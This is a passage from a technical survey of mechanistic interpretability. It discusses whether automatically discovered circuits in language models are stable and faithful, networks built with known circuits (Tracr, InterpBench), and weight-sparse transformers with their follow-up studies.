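*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a similar variety of circuits but interprets it in nearly the opposite way, although the two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu. In its copying task, a model sees a random sequence, then some unrelated tokens, then the start of the sequence again, and has to continue it. After "A B C D … A B C", the right answer is D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

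The circuits seemed specialised. In the largest model, circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5 percent on average, and circuits from different bands by 36.6 percent. This gap is small but statistically reliable, and the other four models also had one. Someone who compared only edges might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

The researchers tested this by starting with the edges common to all five conditions and adding those found for only one band. In the largest model, adding these edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the benefit to other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the benefit to the band the edges were found for. The supposedly specialised edges therefore help with copying in general. They are also unstable, since about 90 percent of them appeared in only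 one of the three runs.

Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of a circuit's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges common to all five recovered much less, especially in the largest model, where they recovered only 14 percent. But they included most of the previous token and induction heads, which are the usual explanation for copying. So the circuits seem to share a mechanism, although ACDC doesn't always include the same edges for it.

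In another test, the researchers swapped activations between prompts from different bands, and the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94 percent of the time in all but the smallest model. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they made the swaps at the layer where swapping worked best, usually close to the end of the model. Activations there may contain little more than the answer, so they could be interchangeable even if the model had reached that answer in different ways.

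Finding no difference between circuits is only informative if the method could have detected one, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of the models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLPs damaged only the recall, which confirmed that the two rules used different parts. ACDC's circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 percent on average, compared with 21 percent for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are as distinct as these, but two mechanisms in a pretrained model might share many more parts. ACDC also keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together, so it would miss mechanisms that differ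 only in the positions where they use the same edges.

A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results, with 94 to 99 percent of the benefit carrying over to other bands.

The paper distinguishes three possible reasons why the circuits vary. The search may be unstable, several small subgraphs may capture the same computation, or the model may have several independent pathways. The results directly support the first two. The researchers say that establishing the third would require selectively removing several circuits. Chen and colleagues' claim that mechanisms exist side by side depends on the third, but the model failed without their first circuit, which suggests that the two circuits they found are not independent pathways.

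### Keeping nodes or keeping edges

How similar two circuits look also depends on whether one compares their nodes or their edges. Chen and colleagues' two name circuits share 4.1 percent of their edges but 64.2 percent of their nodes. Each uses more than two thirds of the model's nodes, which makes a large overlap likely. For the docstring task, the circuits share 11 percent of their edges and 93 percent of their nodes. The circuits differ mostly in how they connect the same nodes.

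The same choice affects how faithful a circuit appears, because a test that keeps whole nodes also keeps edges outside the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the two tests using the edges common to all five conditions. Keeping only those edges gave accuracies from 12 to 62 percent, depending on the model, while keeping every edge that leaves the same nodes gave 51 to 99 percent. The increase was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

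These figures are for a deliberately reduced set of edges, not a complete circuit found by a search, so they don't show that published scores are 85 points too high. The effect can also be reversed, as it was for the original name circuit, perhaps because some of the extra edges push the model away from the right answer. Testing the edges themselves is the safest way to support a claim about edges.

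### How much of the variety comes from a lenient test

Chen and colleagues count a circuit as accurate if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, even if both probabilities are very low. They also ran another method, Edge Pruning, with different random seeds under two requirements. In one set of runs, the circuit had to favour the right answer. The other set used a stricter requirement, that the circuit match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token.

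| Requirement on the name task | Lowest overlap | Edges in every circuit | Average edges per circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the right name | 0.064 | 35 | 320 | 98.7% |
| Match all probabilities | 0.340 | 226 | 499 | 97.0% |

The stricter requirement raised the lowest overlap between two circuits from 6.4 to 34 percent, and from 10.9 to 34.4 percent on the docstring task. The circuits also became larger, but random circuits of this size would overlap by less than 1 percent, so size alone can't explain the increase.

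Chen and colleagues regard the higher overlap as a false sign of stability, because the extra edges reproduce probabilities that have nothing to do with names. They may be right about many of these edges. But the full model produces those probabilities too, and a circuit that only has to rank two names can do so in ways the model doesn't, as the three-edge chain may. The four-neuron network is an extreme case. Either pair of neurons passes if a circuit only has to give the right answer, but if it has to reproduce y exactly, the only circuit is all four neurons together.

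In GPT-2 small, the stricter requirement doesn't lead to a single circuit, so a lenient test explains only part of the variety. The ablation method also affects how much the circuits overlap. The researchers ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it examined the heads. When removed edges carried values from another prompt, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every circuit. When removed edges carried zeros, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and 302 appeared in every circuit. These scores all come from removing everything outside a circuit at once, so they don't show how many of the circuits would still score well if an adversary chose what to remove.

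### When a task mixes several mechanisms

Both interpretations assume that the prompts in a dataset belong together. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested a case where they don't, by combining equal numbers of prompts from two unrelated tasks and searching for one circuit. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which a model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits with 5 percent of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model.

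| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's prompts, but the circuit for the mixture does well on both. Twenty-eight percent of its edges are in both separate circuits, 15 percent are only in the addition circuit, 55 percent are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent are in neither. The search had in effect merged two circuits, and the faithfulness scores did not show this.

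Something similar might happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter, and traced a circuit for each variant separately. They then tested in three models whether circuits transferred between pairs of variants. They counted a circuit as transferring if it did about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for noise.

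| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. The 86 one-way cases are harder to interpret, because a more difficult variant may use everything that an easier one does and more, in which case their mechanisms overlap. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

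All nine pairs for repeated sequences transferred both ways. This is essentially the copying task from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, so that study may have found a single mechanism partly because copying has one. Other tasks could give different results. The results also confirm that structure is a poor guide to function, since the median overlap was 54 percent for pairs that transferred both ways, 55 percent for those that transferred one way, and 45 percent for those that didn't transfer.

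Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They score every edge on each prompt separately, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find one circuit per group. The method separated different tasks perfectly. It also put most prompts from the seven difficult pairs into groups dominated by one variant, although they had told the clustering algorithm how many groups to make. The resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two when prompts were grouped at random. For the other 129 pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping. It can suggest where a task might need dividing, but a person still has to check.

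### When two explanations count as the same

Counting mechanisms requires a rule for when two of them are the same. In the network with four neurons, both pairs detect a difference between the inputs, so they count as one mechanism if the description covers only what they detect, and as two if it also covers how they detect it.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) shows how much the number of circuits can depend on the rule for treating two as the same. Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by how many digits each of the two numbers has, from one to eight, and measured the effect of removing each edge of Gemma 2 2B on each subtask. This gives every subtask a ranking of the edges instead of a circuit with a definite boundary. Two subtasks count as equivalent if the correlation between their rankings is at least α, a chosen threshold.

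With α at 0.6, the subtasks form about five families, such as sums of two numbers of equal length and sums in which the first number is longer. With α at 0.4, they form one family, and as α approaches 1, each subtask becomes its own family. No value of α is obviously right. Under this definition, subtask a can also be equivalent to b, and b to c, without a being equivalent to c.

The number five is arbitrary, but the families still correspond to something real. For some lengths, the model's accuracy changed by more than 20 percentage points when the longer number came second instead of first, and these two kinds of sum belong to different families. This is fairly good evidence that the model handles them differently, which a person who understood addition would not do.

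Sun and Toneva regard two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks could implement both. This avoids having to choose one circuit to represent an algorithm, but the level of description still matters. Only one network implements an interpretation that specifies every detail of a circuit, while every network with the same outputs implements an interpretation that consists of a single step producing the output.

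Nobody can list all the implementations, so they use an approximate test called congruity. It doesn't require knowing either model's algorithm:

1. Make a variant of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect its algorithm.
2. Check whether each model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Closeness here means how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other.
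3. Repeat this many times. If the models use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

They tried this on transformers built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were. On the name task, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

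Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. GPT-2's general next-token prediction scored 0.48 against the task of naming parts of speech, which is higher than the average for two ways of sorting a list. Yet few people would say that next-token prediction and naming parts of speech are the same algorithm.

The test also needs a starting circuit, because step 1 changes only the parts outside it. For the name task, Sun and Toneva used circuits from earlier studies. With one of Chen and colleagues' circuits, they would have held different edges fixed and produced different variants, and the score might have changed. The test therefore depends on which circuit the researcher picks, even though Sun and Toneva's definition of equivalence doesn't require a unique one.

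## Networks built or trained so that their pathways are known

When a search finds an unexpected circuit in GPT-2 small, researchers have no known correct circuit to check it against. The circuits they have found by hand are poor substitutes, because several of them fail the tests they would be used to calibrate. Some researchers have therefore made networks whose pathways they know in advance or can read from the weights.

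When a network's pathways are known, researchers can find errors in a traced circuit even if its outputs match the network's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network that computes with true-or-false values in several steps. Cross-layer transcoders could match its behaviour while replacing the chain of steps with a sum of one-step routes. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that the same thing had happened in their Copenhagen graph, but they couldn't confirm it because they didn't know how the original model worked.

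### Compiling a program into weights

One way to know a network's algorithm is to write the algorithm first. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of operation. Operations that work on each position separately become MLPs, and operations that select some positions and average a value over them become attention heads.

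For example, Miller and colleagues tested a tiny transformer that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The table shows its two steps on the input "xacx".

| Step | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP: is this an "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention head: average so far | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

The compiler represents the program as a graph and works out every value each variable could take. It then turns each operation into an MLP or an attention head, assigns these to layers, and writes out the weight matrices. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. This program needs 14 dimensions, 12 of them for the input.

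Compiled networks look very different from trained ones because most of their weights are zero and none of their features overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while keeping all other weights fixed. The "x" program still worked with six dimensions. A compressed sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. It had apparently begun to store each number's target position as a magnitude, whereas the compiled version used a separate dimension for each position. Compression had changed the algorithm, so the original program no longer correctly described the network and couldn't be used to check the results of other methods.

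### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the networks in *InterpBench* from scratch to follow a chosen circuit. They assigned each variable of an algorithm to a head or an MLP. During training, they made the swaps that researchers use to test causal abstraction, and penalised the network whenever its output differed from the algorithm's.

This doesn't prevent the unassigned parts from affecting the output. Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2, and the assigned part computes it correctly while two other parts output x and −x, which cancel. The network's output is correct, and so is the result of every swap in the assigned part. But swapping activations in just one of the other two parts changes the output, so they are also part of the network's computation. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap activations in unassigned parts and penalise any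 effect on the output.

They made 86 networks this way, 85 from compiled programs and one from a simplified version of the name circuit. The networks' weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. In the 16 networks they analysed most closely, only the parts in the circuit mattered under mean ablation. Parts outside the circuit also mattered under zero ablation, because the training allows them to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes. So even in these networks, the known circuit is correct only for some kinds of ablation.

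On these 16 networks, ACDC recovered the circuits significantly better than learned masks or ordinary EAP, and EAP-IG did not differ significantly from ACDC. Earlier comparisons, based mostly on circuits found by hand, hadn't shown a clear difference between ACDC and learned masks. But on the known circuit in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, EAP did about as well as one version of EAP-IG, so the ranking depends on the network.

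Methods that succeed on such networks may not work on ordinary ones. Each of Gupta's networks performs a single small task, so a method never has to separate one pathway from thousands of others that share the same neurons. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar", since a method might rely on these networks being unusually tidy. Chen and colleagues also point out that scoring against a single target circuit assumes that only one circuit is correct.

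A method that fails on these networks may still work on others. EAP failed here but did nearly as well as any method on the name task in GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues suspect that it failed because training the networks to perfect scores had left them with very small gradients, which is a quirk of how they made the networks. They still argue that a method that can't find these circuits won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which uses the same collection, reports that there is still no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real transformers.

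### Holding most weights at zero

A second approach constrains the network's weights and leaves the algorithm to be learned in training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which almost every weight is zero. Each neuron has only a few input and output connections, which discourages spreading one concept over many neurons.

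Training starts with ordinary dense matrices. After each step, the researchers keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models it ends at about one weight in a thousand. They also keep only a quarter of the activations in most places in the network.

Weight sparsity gives the coordinates of the residual stream a meaning they lack in a dense model, where we can rotate the stream freely. Rotating a sparse model's stream would generally turn zeros into nonzero weights, which the training doesn't allow. Gao and colleagues can therefore use single coordinates (channels) of the stream as nodes, as well as single neurons and single channels inside attention heads. Each edge is one nonzero weight.

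The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they found a circuit by training a mask over the nodes and mean-ablating the nodes it removed. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer.

At equal task performance, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model badly damaged its performance.

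### How the model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP write to the residual stream. One signals that there is a quotation mark of either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
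2. A head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second signal as its value and carries it to the end of the string.
4. A positive value there raises the logit of the double mark, and a negative value raises that of the single mark.

This circuit explains why the head attends where it does, which an attribution graph with frozen attention does not. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found it without starting from the task. They doubt this for the other two circuits they studied in detail, which have more outside connections. They chose all three because they looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret.

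Another circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This suggests that the model will fail on long nested lists, because extra tokens lower the average. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, less than the 0.05 from a single bracket among 20. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's score, because it concerns new inputs and the unpruned model.

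### What sparsity costs

Making a model sparser without changing its total number of weights, including the zeros, shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights shrinks its circuits and improves its predictions. But Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

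Compute is the bigger obstacle, because a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues expect better software to bring some savings, but they think sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

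### Do pruned circuits match the model?

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a February 2026 post by Jacob Drori, repeats the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, though the advantage was less consistent on a third. Drori also found several signs that pruning can produce circuits the model doesn't use.

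In the clearest example, pruning evidently assembled a new behaviour from the model's parts. The task was nonsense. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the right answer was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The circuit got this right more than 95 percent of the time with about 30 nodes, while the sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10.

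Some nodes also changed meaning. One node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned model. In another circuit, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token.

A version of the name task shows how this can mislead. The model has to complete "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people have opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent, but many of the circuits from the 77 successful pruning runs gave it a probability near zero.

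Drori attributes the problem to the pruning method rather than to sparse training. Part of the problem may also be Drori's choice to set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did. With averages, even the "he" and "she" task needed about 100 nodes. The experiments therefore weaken the comparison of circuit sizes, which depends entirely on pruning, but they don't refute the quotation-mark circuit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the standards of causal scrubbing.

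Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid pruning in another follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed one MLP weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it only everywhere else undid at most 25 percent.

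On new text, 15 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao's model passed reliably, as did 9.6 percent in one of Drori's sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. Sparse training therefore makes single weights more meaningful, although most still lack a short description. The rules also describe when a weight matters without explaining what it contributes.

### Replacement or reference?

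The main objection to this approach is that a network made easy to decompose may not show how ordinary networks compute. This wouldn't matter if such networks could replace ordinary ones, but they need 100 to 1,000 times the compute, so replacing the most capable models isn't realistic.

Gao and colleagues therefore tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before each attention layer and MLP. During training, they also ran hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalised differences between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's.

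They then changed one channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in a dense model. Switching the channel for the type of quotation mark made a four-layer dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit, intended to make the model end a line with a colon, worked less well. These results show that bridges can be used to find useful directions in the dense model, but not that both models use the same pathway. The researchers call the results preliminary and suggest building bridged models for narrow subjects such as deception.

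Sparsifying an existing model doesn't guarantee that it keeps the same pathways. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's attention sparse. In GPT-2, the resulting attention patterns matched the original ones only to a limited extent, though more than expected by chance. The paper treats this reorganisation as the purpose of the method, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to explain the original GPT-2.

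The more convincing reply is that sparse networks can serve as a reference for testing other methods. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time. The weights are dense. Most of the neurons appear to have a clear meaning, so they provide a known set of features in a model that processes real language.

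The researchers tried to recover the neurons of one layer with a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder, each given exactly the right number of features. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and its closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. This supports using transcoders to trace pathways, but even under these favourable conditions their matches were far from exact.

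Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mostly reflected a mixture of about 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings, as the theory of superposition predicts. This shows that squeezing many features into fewer neurons can make the neurons polysemantic, but neurons in ordinary models may have become polysemantic in another way, since those models weren't trained to imitate a sparse one.
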